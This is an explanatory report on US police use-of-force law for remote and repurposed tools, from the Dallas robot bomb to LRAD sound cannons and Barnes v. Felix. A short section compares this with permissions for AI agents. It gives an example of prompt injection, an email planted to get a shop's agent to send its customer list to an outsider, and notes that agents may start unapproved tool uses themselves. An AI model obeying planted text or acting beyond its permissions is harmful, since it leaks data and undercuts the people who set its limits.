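# Police Use-of-Force Rules for Repurposed and Remote Tools, and Their Lessons for Authorizing AI Agents

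## The Dallas robot bomb and the legal standard for police force

Use-of-force rules govern when police may use physical force on a person, by hand or with any device, and how much they may use. In the United States, these rules come from the Constitution, state statutes and police departments' written policies. The leading court decisions concern officers who stood near the person they hurt and used their hands or a service weapon. Police can also use force through a device they acquired for another job (a repurposed tool) or one they operate from somewhere else (a remote tool). In the best-known American case, police in Dallas, Texas, used a tool that was both when they killed a gunman with a bomb-disposal robot in July 2016.

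### Dallas, July 7 and 8, 2016

On the evening of July 7, about 800 people marched through downtown Dallas to protest the recent police killings of two Black men, Philando Castile in Minnesota and Alton Sterling in Louisiana. Just before 9 p.m., as the march wound down, a 25-year-old Army Reserve veteran named Micah Johnson parked beside El Centro community college and opened fire on police, killing five officers. Counts of the wounded differ. *Remote Killing and the Fourth Amendment* (Wanebo, 2018) gives a dozen people, most of them officers, while the Congressional Research Service's *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* gives seven officers.

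Johnson, who was also wounded, shot his way into the college. About fifteen minutes after the first shot, police had trapped him in a back hallway, where he took cover behind a brick corner. To reach him, officers would have had to cross some thirty feet of open hallway or come through a door within a few feet of his rifle. The hallway had no windows, so snipers outside could not help. The standoff lasted more than four hours. Negotiators talked with Johnson for much of it, and the two sides exchanged fire several times. According to Wanebo, Johnson taunted the police, asked how many officers he had killed, and told them he had planted bombs.

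Around 12:30 a.m. the police chief, David Brown, left the city's emergency operations center for a press conference and asked for plans to end the standoff. When he came back fifteen minutes later, officers proposed sending a bomb-disposal robot around the brick corner to detonate an explosive next to Johnson. Brown made up his mind in the car on the way to a hospital to meet the families of the dead officers, and told the mayor when they arrived. At the college, meanwhile, negotiations had broken down and another gunfight had started. Bomb-squad officers drove the robot down the hallway. Johnson shot at it without effect. Just before 1:30 a.m. the police set off the explosive and killed him.

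About an hour passed between Chief Brown's request and the explosion. Brown authorized the killing from elsewhere in the city, and the officers who carried it out were relatively safe. Accounts differ on what he requested. According to Wanebo, he asked for creative ways to end the standoff, which left many options open. The Congressional Research Service reports that he ordered his tactical team to find a way to "neutralize" Johnson without endangering more officers, which suggests he already had force in mind.

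The robot was ordinary police equipment. Joh (2016), in *Policing Police Robots*, stresses that its makers had not designed it to harm people and that it could not make its own decisions. She calls its use in Dallas the first time American police deliberately used a robot armed with deadly force, meaning force that carries a substantial risk of death or serious injury. According to the Congressional Research Service, departments usually use such robots to inspect crime scenes, help in hostage negotiations or defuse bombs, though some had already fitted them to deliver tear gas or smoke grenades. The Defense Department reportedly transferred 479 bomb-disposal robots to police agencies between 2006 and 2014. Lawyers dispute whether the Dallas killing was lawful, but the constitutional test is the same one that courts apply to a shooting or a painful arm hold.

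### The reasonableness standard

The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures." Police seize a person when they use physical force to stop or restrain them, or when the person submits to a show of authority. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Supreme Court held that killing a suspect is also a seizure and must therefore be reasonable.

The case began on the night of October 3, 1974, when two Memphis officers answered a call about a prowler. One of them, Elton Hymon, went behind the house, heard a door slam and saw someone run across the yard to a six-foot chain-link fence. With his flashlight, Hymon could see Edward Garner's face and hands but no weapon, and he was "reasonably sure" that Garner was unarmed. Hymon ordered him to halt. When Garner started to climb the fence, Hymon was convinced that he would get away once he was over, and shot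 him in the back of the head. Garner was fifteen and had taken ten dollars and a purse.

The Court weighed Garner's interest in his own life, and society's interest in trying suspects in court, against the state's interest in catching them. It concluded that an officer may use deadly force against a fleeing suspect only if the force is necessary to prevent the escape and the officer has probable cause (solid factual grounds) to believe that the suspect is likely to kill or seriously injure the officer or anyone else. The officer must also give a warning when feasible.

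Tennessee had defended an old common-law rule that let officers kill any fleeing felon they could not otherwise catch. The Court rejected it partly because police weapons had changed. The rule developed when an officer could kill almost only in a hand-to-hand struggle that put his own life at risk. American police did not carry handguns until the second half of the nineteenth century. Once they did, they could kill people who were running away, so the unchanged rule became much harsher in practice.

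*Graham v. Connor* (1989) extended the reasonableness standard to all force that police use in a stop or arrest, deadly or not. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic man in Charlotte, North Carolina, felt an insulin reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a convenience store for orange juice. He saw a long line, hurried out and asked the friend to drive him elsewhere. A police officer named Connor found this suspicious and stopped the car. Other officers arrived, handcuffed Graham, dismissed his friend's explanation and threw Graham headfirst into a patrol car. By the time Connor learned that nothing had happened at the store, Graham had a broken foot, cuts on his wrists and an injured shoulder.

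The lower courts had asked, among other things, whether the officers acted in good faith or maliciously. The Supreme Court dropped that inquiry into motive. What counts is whether a reasonable officer, knowing what this officer knew, could have used the force, and the Court named three factors for deciding it:

- how severe the suspected crime was;
- whether the suspect posed an immediate threat to the safety of the officers or others;
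- whether the suspect was actively resisting arrest or trying to escape by flight.

It then sent the case back for the lower courts to apply the new test.

In *Graham*, the Supreme Court also cautioned judges about second-guessing officers. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, still tells its trial judges in nearly the same words to balance the gravity of the intrusion against the government's need for it. They must take the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight, and allow for officers having to make split-second judgments in circumstances that are "tense, uncertain, and rapidly evolving."

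Some courts took this deference further and looked only at the instant of danger. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). Officer Roberto Felix had stopped Ashtian Barnes near Houston over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive off, Felix jumped onto the doorsill of the moving car and, two seconds later, fired the first of two shots that killed him. The lower courts considered only those two seconds and found the shooting lawful. The justices unanimously told them to reconsider the case, because the inquiry into reasonableness "has no time limit" and earlier events can make a suspect's conduct look more or less threatening. They did not decide whether an officer's own role in creating the danger counts against him. Under *Barnes*, a court reviewing the Dallas bombing would consider the whole night, including the hours of negotiation.

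Wanebo finds that *Garner* and *Graham* explicitly assume that officers who use force decide in a split second, and implicitly assume that they are fairly close to the person and can see him. Neither assumption fits Dallas well. Brown had time to ask for proposals and think one over, and the officers had no line of sight to Johnson. The legal test still applies in such a case, but much of the reason for deferring to the officer is weaker.

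### Constitution, statute and department policy

Three layers of rules bind an American police officer, and *Garner* involved all three. The Fourth Amendment is the outermost. Different people write each layer, and breaking each one usually has a different consequence.

| Layer | Who sets the rule | Usual consequence of a breach | What happened in *Garner* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Courts, by interpreting the Fourth Amendment | A lawsuit for damages | Garner's father sued; the Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not allow the shooting |
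| State statute | The state legislature | Criminal prosecution | The statute allowed the shooting; a grand jury took no action |
| Department policy | The police department | Discipline, up to dismissal | The policy allowed deadly force in burglary cases; a review board took no action |

The layers and their consequences don't always match one to one. For instance, federal prosecutors can charge an officer who willfully violates someone's constitutional rights. But the layers operate separately. An officer who breaks a strict department policy may lose his job but owe no damages, because the Constitution allowed what he did. Hymon was in the reverse position, since he had followed both the statute and the policy but the Constitution did not allow the shooting.

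State laws and department rules can restrict force more than the Constitution does but cannot permit force it forbids, according to a case summary from the Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs (1991). Many departments had adopted stricter rules well before *Garner*. In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court cited a 1982 survey in which 7.5 percent of departmental and municipal policies explicitly permitted deadly force against any felon and 86.8 percent explicitly did not. The justices treated those policies as evidence that a stricter constitutional rule would not cripple law enforcement, so department policies can influence constitutional rules. This matters for new tools because a department can write a rule before anyone uses the tool, whereas a court has to wait for someone to be hurt and sue.

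Officers often find all three layers in a single document. The force policy of the Indio Police Department in California lists factors for judging whether force is reasonable, attaches a copy of *Graham*, and cites the state's penal code beside individual provisions. Officers are to consider the factors "as time and circumstances permit."

Qualified immunity makes damages harder to win than the table suggests. Under this doctrine, officials owe no damages unless their conduct violated clearly established law. The U.S. Supreme Court restated that rule in *Zorn v. Linton* in March 2026. A Vermont police sergeant had removed a protester from a sit-in at the state capitol by twisting her arm into a wristlock and lifting her to her feet. *The Supreme Court Update* (Brantingham, Blodger and colleagues, 2026) explains that the sergeant won because courts generally need an earlier case holding that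 an officer who acted in similar circumstances violated the Constitution, and the appeals court had not found one close enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, one of three dissenters, wrote that the Court had made the doctrine an "absolute shield" for police, as Fischer (2026) reports in *Justices Reverse Appeals Court on Qualified Immunity for Officer*.

Qualified immunity favors the first officer to use a tool in a new way, because there will seldom be an earlier case with similar facts. Without one, even a court that thinks the force was excessive may award nothing against him. Some suits still proceed. In June 2026 the Supreme Court let stand a ruling that a jury could decide whether a former Los Angeles officer's final two shots at a man with a knife were excessive, according to Police1's *SCOTUS declines to block use of force lawsuit against former LAPD officer* (2026). A city cannot claim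 qualified immunity, so if its own policy or custom caused the violation, it can owe damages even when the officer is immune. In *Garner* the appeals court excused Hymon because he had relied on the statute in good faith, but the claim against the city continued. A department that approves a use of a tool in writing therefore takes on some of the legal risk.

### AI agents and the problem they share with the robot

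An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by using software tools. Each action it takes with a tool, such as sending an email or running a command, is a tool call. A permission is a rule, enforced by software outside the model, that lets the agent make certain tool calls. Some systems also use approval prompts, which ask a person to allow or refuse a tool call before it runs. Prompt injection is text that someone plants in material the agent will read to make it act against its user's wishes. For example, if a shop lets an agent read and answer customers' emails, a stranger could send an email with an instruction to forward the shop's customer list to an outside address. The agent could send the list with the same tool it uses to reply to customers.

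The Dallas robot raises the same problem with a physical tool, because an arm built to move bombs away from people can also deliver one. A police department buys a robot, or a business connects an email tool, for one purpose, but the tool can also do other things. Someone has to decide which of those other uses to allow. A police chief can decide during an incident, or an elected body can decide in advance, as San Francisco's supervisors tried to do when they voted on police robots in 2022.

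The comparison with AI agents is limited because people in Dallas thought of the new use, proposed it to a superior and steered the robot down the hallway. The robot did only what they commanded, whereas an agent chooses its own tool calls. An unapproved use can therefore start with the model itself, as well as with its user or with a stranger who planted text in an email. Police robots carry a similar risk from outsiders. Joh observes in *Police Robots Need to Be Regulated to Avoid Potential Risks* that a gun may misfire but nobody can hack it, whereas a third party might take over an armed robot.

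## Deciding whether a tool's effect counts as force

A court asks whether force was reasonable only after someone has shown that police used force or seized a person. Nobody disputes that a pistol is force, but officers who used a loudspeaker, a parked truck or a robot can argue that they only gave an order or put an object in the way. If a court agrees, the constitutional limits on force do not apply. American courts have mostly answered such arguments by looking at what the tool did to the person, regardless of what it is called or why it was bought.

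### A truck, a bumper and a bullet

On the night of October 23, 1984, Brower fled from California police in a stolen car for about twenty miles. According to his heirs, the police parked an eighteen-wheel truck across both lanes of the highway just past a curve, left it unlit, and aimed a patrol car's headlights to blind him as he approached. Brower hit the truck and died. An appeals court found no seizure, because he could have stopped at any point before the crash.

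The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Brower v. Inyo County* (1989). It held that police seize a person when they end his freedom of movement "through means intentionally applied." It is enough that he was stopped by "the very instrumentality set in motion or put in place" for that purpose, which can be a freight truck as well as a gun.

Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the opinion, showed the limits of the rule with two examples involving police cars. If a parked police car slips its brake and pins a passerby to a wall, the passerby can probably sue over the accident, but the police have not seized him, even if he turns out to be a wanted murderer who was running from two officers at the time. If an officer deliberately sideswipes a fleeing car and makes it crash, the police have seized the driver.

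The officers' hopes carry little weight in this test. The roadblock would stop Brower by collision if he did not brake, even though the police may well have hoped he would brake in time. Scalia warned that if courts drew the line too finely, an officer who meant only to club a man with his gun, but shot him when it went off by accident, could claim he had not seized him. The heirs still had to show that the seizure was unreasonable, and the justices sent the case back for the lower courts to consider whether the police had set up the roadblock in a way likely to kill.

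In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a case in which the tool was a patrol car. A Georgia deputy clocked Victor Harris at 73 miles per hour in a 55 zone, and Harris fled at more than 85. After nearly ten miles, another deputy, Timothy Scott, got permission by radio for a maneuver that spins a fleeing car to a stop. Scott instead rammed Harris's car from behind with his push bumper. Harris's car ran down an embankment and overturned, and the crash left him quadriplegic.

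Scott conceded that he had seized Harris, but the two disputed whether ramming Harris's car counted as "deadly force." Harris argued that it did, and that Scott therefore had to meet the conditions in *Garner*. According to FLETC, the federal government's police training centers, lower courts had for years read *Garner* as a set of rigid preconditions. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that *Garner* had created no "magical on/off switch" and that all that mattered was whether Scott had acted reasonably. It then weighed the risk to Harris against the risk to the drivers, pedestrians and officers he had endangered by choosing to flee. Ramming the car was highly likely to injure or kill Harris, though less certain to do so than a shot to the back of the head. Eight justices found the ramming reasonable, while John Paul Stevens would have left the question to a jury.

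After *Scott*, a judge estimates how badly a particular use of a bumper was likely to hurt someone, and can decide the case without first putting the bumper in a category.

Unlike both of those drivers, Roxanne Torres did not stop. By her account, two New Mexico state police officers walked up to her car in Albuquerque at dawn on July 15, 2014, while looking for someone else. She saw their guns, took them for carjackers and drove away. The officers fired thirteen shots and hit her twice in the back. She escaped, stole another car, drove 75 miles to a hospital and was arrested the next day. An appeals court ruled that the officers had not seized her, because their bullets had failed to stop her.

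The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that ruling, five to three, in *Torres v. Madrid* (2021). It held that police seize a person when they apply physical force to her body with intent to restrain her, even if she gets away. The seizure lasts only as long as the force does, so the officers seized Torres for the instant that the bullets struck. The Court knew of no early common-law case about force from a distance. The closest it found was a 1605 case in which officers arrested the Countess of Rutland for debt by touching her with a ceremonial mace. The Court saw no reason to treat a bullet differently from a hand. Wanebo had read the earlier cases the same way in 2018 and counted at least two seizures of Micah Johnson in Dallas, one by the police bullet that wounded him in the street and one by the bomb.

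The U.S. Supreme Court has held that force applied by accident, or for a purpose other than restraint, is not a seizure, a condition that matters for unusual tools. Courts judge the purpose by what the officers did, not by what they felt. If police never touch the person, they seize her only if they actually stop her or get her to submit.

In dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch asked what counts as a touch. He imagined pepper spray entering a runner's lungs, a laser damaging a driver's eyes, and a stun grenade's noise injuring a fleeing man's eardrum. The majority declined to say, but three years earlier the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont had decided a case about people whom police had hurt with sound.

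### The loudspeaker on 57th Street

The Second Circuit's *Edrei v. Bratton* (2018), also cited as *Edrei v. Maguire*, concerned a long-range acoustic device, or LRAD. The LRAD was developed for the U.S. military after the 2000 attack on the destroyer USS Cole. A ship's crew could use it to hail an approaching boat and, if the boat kept coming, to drive it off with painful noise, which is called area denial.

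The New York Police Department bought two large units, the Model 3300, before the 2004 Republican National Convention. A department representative said at the time that they were for directing crowds to safety in a disaster, but the units also had the area denial function. For some years the police used them only occasionally, mainly as loudspeakers.

In 2010 the department's Disorder Control Unit tested the Model 3300 in an empty parking lot in the Bronx. From 320 feet away, the unit measured spoken commands at 102 decibels and the area denial tone at 110. It took no readings closer to the device, in what it called a "potential danger area." The unit warned in its report that the device could damage hearing and cause pain above 120 decibels. Soon afterward the department bought a portable version, the Model 100X, about the size of a briefcase. The manufacturer advised against using it within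 10 to 20 meters of people, and a diagram on the control panel showed that operators should keep everyone at least 10 meters from the front during continuous operation.

On December 3, 2014, a grand jury declined to indict the officer who put Eric Garner, an unarmed Black man (unconnected with *Tennessee v. Garner*), in a fatal chokehold. Protesters marched through Manhattan the following night. Sometime after 1 a.m., officers made several arrests at 57th Street and Madison Avenue while a crowd watched and filmed. Some people shouted at the police to release the arrestees, and several heard what sounded like a bottle breaking, but nobody interfered. Officers used pepper spray without warning. Seconds later, Lieutenant John Maguire and Officer Mike Poletto switched on the Model 100X's alarm tone. For about three minutes they walked down 57th Street, alternating bursts of the tone with orders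 to stay on the sidewalk, sometimes less than ten feet behind people who were already leaving.

Six people sued, many of them activists and journalists. They reported ear pain, migraines, vertigo and ringing in the ears. One man's doctor told him that the pressure of the sound had pushed a bone in his ear inward and damaged a nerve. His hearing improved after a course of steroids.

The trial judge dismissed the plaintiffs' Fourth Amendment claim but let the plaintiffs proceed under the Fourteenth Amendment, which also forbids excessive force and does not require a seizure. This matters for crowd-control tools because police often use them to make people move rather than to detain them. The Fourteenth Amendment test resembles the one in *Graham*, but its listed factors also include the person's injuries and any effort by the officers to limit the force.

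Maguire and Poletto argued that the device works only by sound, which is not an instrument of force. The Second Circuit answered that they should have looked at the physical effect rather than the mode of delivery. It had already held that pepper spray, which works by chemistry rather than impact, is significant force because it causes pain and incapacitates people. The area denial tone does the same, and the department's own report gave this as the tone's purpose.

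The officers also pointed out that the loudspeaker can help police avoid using force. The judges compared the device to a riot stick, which an officer can use to direct traffic or to beat someone. They wrote that when a tool has two such uses, there is all the more reason to judge "the particular action and ensuing effect, not the device itself."

### What the decibels show

The manufacturer's product sheet gave the Model 100X a maximum of 136 decibels at one meter. Decibels are logarithmic: each step of 10 means ten times the sound intensity. For a small source that radiates equally in all directions, the energy spreads over a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance. The level at a distance of r meters is then

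L(r) = 136 − 20 × log₁₀(r),

a drop of about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles.

| Distance | Estimated level | Comparison with the figures in *Edrei* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 136 dB | Above 120, where pain begins; just below 140, where short exposure can cause permanent damage |
| 3 m (about ten feet) | 126 dB | Within the range the police report called dangerous |
| 10 m (the control panel's limit) | 116 dB | Within the 110 to 120 at which federal health guidance warns of hearing loss from short exposure |
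| 20 m (the outer limit in the guidelines) | 110 dB | At the bottom of that range |

By this estimate, the level falls to 120 decibels at a little over six meters, so people ten feet from the device at full volume would have been well inside the danger zone. Over the manufacturer's range of 10 to 20 meters, the estimated level drops from 116 to 110 decibels. The manufacturer's warning therefore leaves some margin below the threshold of pain, but little or none below the lowest level at which hearing loss is a concern.

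The formula is only a rough guide, because an LRAD concentrates its sound in a cone 30 to 45 degrees wide. Close to a large flat emitter, the sound waves hardly spread, so the level in the beam falls more slowly than the formula predicts. This effect is stronger for big units than for a briefcase-sized one. Farther out, the beam widens and the 6-decibel rule roughly applies again. Someone standing to the side hears much less than the level in the table, while buildings along a street can reflect extra sound onto people in the beam.

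The department's test of the larger Model 3300, which measured 110 decibels at 320 feet, illustrates the problem. The same formula gives about 150 decibels at one meter, but the Second Circuit put the maximum for such devices at 146. The sound apparently lost less crossing the parking lot than simple spreading would predict. The formula also puts the 120-decibel line about 31 meters from the device, well inside the area where the police took no readings.

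The test also suggests that the switch between "loudspeaker" and "area denial" is a poor boundary between speech and force. Spoken commands were only 8 decibels quieter than the alarm. If the portable model had a similar gap, an order shouted through it at full volume would reach about 118 decibels at ten feet. A rule based on effect would have to limit the sound level where people are standing, in both modes.

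Nobody measured the sound on 57th Street, and the volume setting is unknown. The judges inferred from the injuries that it was very high.

### Why novelty did not protect the officers

Maguire and Poletto also claimed qualified immunity on the ground that no earlier decision had found any use of an acoustic device unconstitutional. The same appeals court had dealt with that kind of argument earlier in 2014, in *Terebesi v. Torreso*. In that case, a Connecticut tactical team with a warrant to search for drugs had thrown stun grenades into a house and charged in. One officer shot and killed a man inside, a grenade started a fire, and the team found drug paraphernalia and a fiftieth of an ounce of what looked like crack cocaine.

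The Second Circuit found it obvious that the limits on police force cover an explosive device thrown into a home, although neither it nor the Supreme Court had yet ruled on stun grenades. Courts had already applied those limits to firearms, tear gas, police dogs, batons, Tasers and tight handcuffs, and the court said officers could not claim immunity "every time a novel method is used to inflict injury." In a footnote, the judges called for "some measure of abstraction and common sense" about new weapons and cited articles that mentioned sound guns.

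Once the stun grenade counted as force, whether the officers had used it lawfully still depended on whether they had checked that the room was empty and whether the people inside were likely to be violent. Other courts had upheld the use of stun grenades against dangerous suspects, but every appeals court that had considered their use in routine searches had found it questionable.

After *Terebesi*, the Second Circuit rejected the claim that officers could not have known the rules covered sound. It held that police violate clearly established law if they purposely use an LRAD in a way that can cause serious injury in order to move nonviolent protesters onto the sidewalk.

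The judges called this a narrow ruling. The officers had appealed before either side presented evidence, so the court had to accept the protesters' account and videos as true. Evidence could still show that the crowd was more violent, the volume lower or the distance greater than the protesters alleged, or that Maguire and Poletto did not know what the device could do. The protesters also alleged that the department had not trained its officers properly on the LRAD and that its force rules did not cover the device. Those failures might help the two officers keep their immunity, while supporting the separate claim against the city. The court thought a properly calibrated LRAD might be a lawful way to order a crowd to disperse, or perhaps even to compel it to, and did not ban the device.

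The officers asked the Supreme Court to take the case, stressing that no court had decided "whether and when sound constitutes force." The justices declined on May 20, 2019, according to SCOTUSblog's *Maguire v. Edrei* (2019), which sets no precedent. They later reversed the same appeals court in *Zorn v. Linton*, the wristlock case. That decision makes the immunity part of *Edrei* less secure, because the *Edrei* judges had relied on cases about batons, bent wrists and pepper spray. A future court might find those cases too different from one about a loudspeaker. It could then award no damages even if it agreed that painful sound is force.

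### Robots that pin, block, disarm or threaten

A robot that delivers tear gas is easy to classify because the gas affects a person's eyes and lungs the same way whether an officer or a robot delivers it. Wanebo reports that tactical teams also use robots to open doors and drive people out of hiding places. A robot that works by its weight, position or appearance is harder to classify.

Suppose an officer steers a heavy robot against a man and holds him to a wall. The robot touches his body and the officer plainly means to restrain him, so under *Torres* this is a seizure even if he gets free. *Terebesi* is a close comparison because it involved a ballistic shield, which is also not a weapon. The raid plan called for an officer to use the shield to pin anyone he met to the floor. The Second Circuit treated the pinning as part of the planned force and held that the people who wrote and approved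 such a plan could be liable. If the robot instead rolled into the man because its operator had lost the radio link, the case would look more like the slipped brake in *Brower*, an accident the man could sue over but not a seizure.

Police can seize a man without touching him by parking a robot in the doorway of the room he is in. Like the truck in *Brower*, the robot is a physical obstacle that police put in place to stop someone. They have seized him if he stays because he cannot get past it, much as if they had locked the door, but not if he climbs out of a window. As long as nobody is likely to run into the robot and get hurt, the harm is slight, and a court would mainly ask whether the police had grounds to hold him.

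In September 2016, Los Angeles County sheriff's deputies ended a standoff by using a robot, typically used for bomb disposal, to take a rifle from a barricaded suspect, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report that Wanebo cites. In *Torres* the U.S. Supreme Court noted that seizing an object means taking possession of it, so the deputies seized the rifle as soon as the robot had it. Whether they also used force on the man depends on how the robot got it. Lifting the rifle off the ground beside him would neither touch him nor cause him pain. The same is true of a drone that picks up a weapon with a magnet. Wrenching the rifle out of his hands would pull on his body through the gun, and a court would probably call that force. The deputies were also trying to arrest him, though they could say that they wanted only the weapon.

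The effect test gives the least guidance about threats. During the 1992 siege at Ruby Ridge, Idaho, FBI agents sent a robot carrying a telephone for negotiations and a mounted shotgun to Randy Weaver's cabin. Weaver did not pick up the phone. A pointed gun frightens people but causes no injury unless it fires. Under *Torres*, sending the robot is at most a show of authority, which becomes a seizure only if the person submits. Weaver stayed inside, but it is hard to say that he submitted to the robot, because agents had already surrounded the cabin. In a separate opinion in *Brower*, Justice Stevens preferred to ask whether a reasonable person would have felt free to leave, and he assumed that the Fourth Amendment protects people from a uniformed officer who brandishes a weapon. None of these decisions settles whether fear alone counts as force.

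In *Terebesi*, the Second Circuit gave a police chief immunity for simply deciding to send a tactical team, because no clearly established right protected people from its deployment. It denied him immunity for helping plan what the team would do on arrival. By the same reasoning, officers who send an armed robot to someone's door might not be liable for sending it but could still be liable for planning to fire its weapon.

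## Judging one use of force by an operator who is out of danger

Once a court finds that police used force, it must decide whether the force was reasonable. An officer who steers a robot from a stairwell is usually safe and has time to think, so the court has less reason to defer to his judgment.

Courts don't require police to choose the least harmful means that would have worked, and Wanebo points out that this rule also fits poorly when the operator is out of danger. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), the Supreme Court explained that such a requirement would hamper "swift, on-the-spot decisions." That reason is weak when a police chief has an hour to decide. But the Court had also given a second reason, which applies however much time police have. A judge looking back can almost always imagine a gentler alternative, so the requirement could make nearly any search or seizure unlawful.

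The presumption that officers decide in a split second can also hide differences between cases. For example, one officer might shoot a man who suddenly draws a pistol, while a police sniper might shoot a man who has held a gun for hours without doing anything new. If a court asks only whether the man was armed when the officer fired, the two cases look the same.

Police may use deadly force to protect other people as well as themselves, so force can be lawful even when the operator is safe. An operator who is out of danger cannot claim self-defense, so the justification has to come from a danger to someone else. In Dallas, the tactical officers at the ends of the hallway had been under rifle fire.

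### Whether the means matters

In *Was using the Dallas robot bomb legal?*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, the law professor Eugene Volokh argued that the robot made no legal difference. In his view, police may try to kill someone when they have good reason to think that he is about to kill others and that nothing less will stop him, whether they use a rifle or a robot carrying a bomb. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union agreed on the law but warned that police could overuse a weapon that is easy to use and relatively safe for them.

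Ryan Calo, a law professor who specializes in robotics, also saw no new legal issue. *Why It's Legal for Police to Kill With a Robot* (Roberts, 2016) reports that Calo thought the bombing unsettled people because they expect police to kill with firearms, and that they would have felt the same if officers had dropped an anvil on Johnson. Calo opposed using armed robots in routine stops, where he thought they would make officers less aware of the situation and make it easier to escalate.

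Both arguments assume that killing is justified, but using a remote tool can affect whether it is. An officer face to face with a gunman may have to shoot at once or die. If a robot takes his place, police may be able to wait, because nobody has to shoot to save a robot. Volokh's own condition, that killing must be necessary, is then harder to meet. Calo makes a similar point about routine stops, that an operator watching through a camera may see a threat that does not exist.

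In Verdict's *What's the Matter With "Bomb Robots"?*, written the week after the bombing, law professor Michael Dorf considered whether the police were justified in killing Johnson. Soldiers may kill an enemy who has not surrendered even if they could capture him, but police may not do the same to a suspect, because he has a right to a trial. Dorf therefore asked who had fired first in the last exchange, whether anyone was in imminent danger when the police decided to kill Johnson, and whether more negotiation might have worked. He noted that *Garner* fits the case poorly, because it concerns a fleeing suspect and Johnson was cornered. He agreed with Volokh that if it was reasonable to shoot Johnson, it was reasonable to blow him up.

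In *Excessive Lethal Force*, Hamilton (2017) argues that the type and amount of lethal force can make it unconstitutional even when the suspect is very dangerous to others. *Scott v. Harris* gives her some support, because the justices weighed how likely the ramming was to kill the driver. If that likelihood matters when police ram a car, it should also matter when they use a bomb.

The argument is most convincing when the stronger weapon endangers more people. For example, police who are allowed to shoot a gunman in an apartment are not allowed to demolish the building to get him. The argument is less convincing when both weapons would almost certainly kill the suspect and nobody else is close enough to be hurt, because courts do not require police to use the least harmful means.

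Which description fits Dallas depends on whether one considers the harm the bomb did or the harm police risked by using it. Dorf observed that the bomb went off in an isolated area and hurt only its target. But Johnson had told police that he had planted bombs, and Wanebo points out that they could not know whether he had explosives on him that their bomb would set off. Dozens of officers and about fifty students and staff were still in the building. *Graham* bars courts from using hindsight, so a court should judge the police by the larger explosion they risked. On that view, Hamilton is right that the choice of a bomb needed its own justification. Police could have justified it by saying that a rifle would not have worked around a brick corner.

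### *Barnes v. Felix* and the time before the force

Until *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), some federal courts would have ignored most of these questions in a lawsuit, because their "moment of threat" rule allowed them to consider only the instant of danger.

Howe reports in *Supreme Court revives excessive force suit against officer* that Ashtian Barnes was driving his girlfriend's rental car to pick up her daughter from day care. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion describes the rest. Felix stopped the car over the tolls and asked for a license and proof of insurance. Barnes said he might have some identification in the trunk, opened the trunk from his seat and turned off the engine. Felix, with a hand on his holster, told him to get out. Barnes opened the door but restarted the engine. As the car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill with his gun drawn and twice shouted at Barnes not to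 move. Felix's head was above the roof, so he could not see inside when he fired. The car moved for about five seconds in all.

Precedent required Judge Patrick Higginbotham to consider only the last two seconds, and on that basis his opinion for the appeals court found the shooting lawful. In a separate opinion, he criticized that precedent and said he would have found the shooting unreasonable considering all the facts.

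Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the Supreme Court's opinion, agreed that courts must consider "the totality of the circumstances." The moment of the shooting will often matter most, but earlier events can help either side. Kagan's example was *Plumhoff v. Rickard* (2014), in which police chased a driver for more than five minutes, sometimes at over 100 miles per hour. His car had nearly stopped when an officer fired into it. The Court found the shooting justified because the chase gave officers good reason to think he would drive off again and endanger others.

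Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by three other justices, wrote separately about drivers who flee a traffic stop. The officer can let the driver go, chase him, shoot at his tires or try to grab the car. Kavanaugh found every option dangerous and stressed that the officer has only seconds to choose. Little of this reasoning applies to a planned robot operation, because a man trapped in a hallway cannot drive off into traffic and the police can discuss their options before they act. Kavanaugh's warning that doing nothing can also endanger the public does still apply.

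The justices left open whether an officer's part in creating the danger counts against him, and remote tools will often raise that question. Suppose police send a robot with tear gas into a room where an armed man is hiding. He runs out with his gun raised, and officers kill him. The threat is real when they fire, but the robot drove him toward them. After *Barnes*, a court may consider the use of the robot as part of the events leading up to the shooting, but it may still decide that the police's part in causing the confrontation makes no difference.

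For planned force, *Barnes* lets courts consider the hours in which police chose a tool, rejected others, and waited or stopped waiting. *Temporal Standards in Police Use-of-Force Analysis* (2026), a commentary in a forensic psychiatry journal, predicts that lawyers may now ask expert witnesses whether a threat was imminent and whether officers had reasonable alternatives. But *Barnes* is about timing, and it does not require judges to defer less to an officer who had hours to think, or to fault him for passing over a gentler method.

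### What lower courts have done with the wider view

On September 18, 2025, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled against Barnes's family again. It held that Felix had acted reasonably on the totality of the circumstances, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Backs Officer in Deadly Force Case Using New Test* (2025). Higginbotham wrote this opinion too. According to 600 Camp's *Qualified Immunity, On Remand* (2025), the court this time considered the whole stop, including that Barnes had ignored commands and tried to drive away on a busy freeway, and found that he had put both Felix and the public at immediate risk.

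The family's lawyers asked the Supreme Court in February 2026 to take the case again. Fomby and Fomby (2026) argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the Fifth Circuit has in effect let police shoot any driver who might flee, and that it relied mainly on a misreading of Kavanaugh's opinion. They quote the Fifth Circuit's finding that Barnes "could have started a perilous high-speed chase." They also object that the court decided the point without full briefs or argument, although every party had told it that it was not well placed to decide it. The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, made much the same criticism and thought a jury should have decided whether Felix acted reasonably.

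These are the views of the losing side and an ally, and the Fifth Circuit has not sided with every officer since. In December 2025, it reversed a judgment in favor of a police officer in Lake Worth, Texas, who had shot and killed Estevan Ramirez as he fled (Fifth Circuit, 2025).

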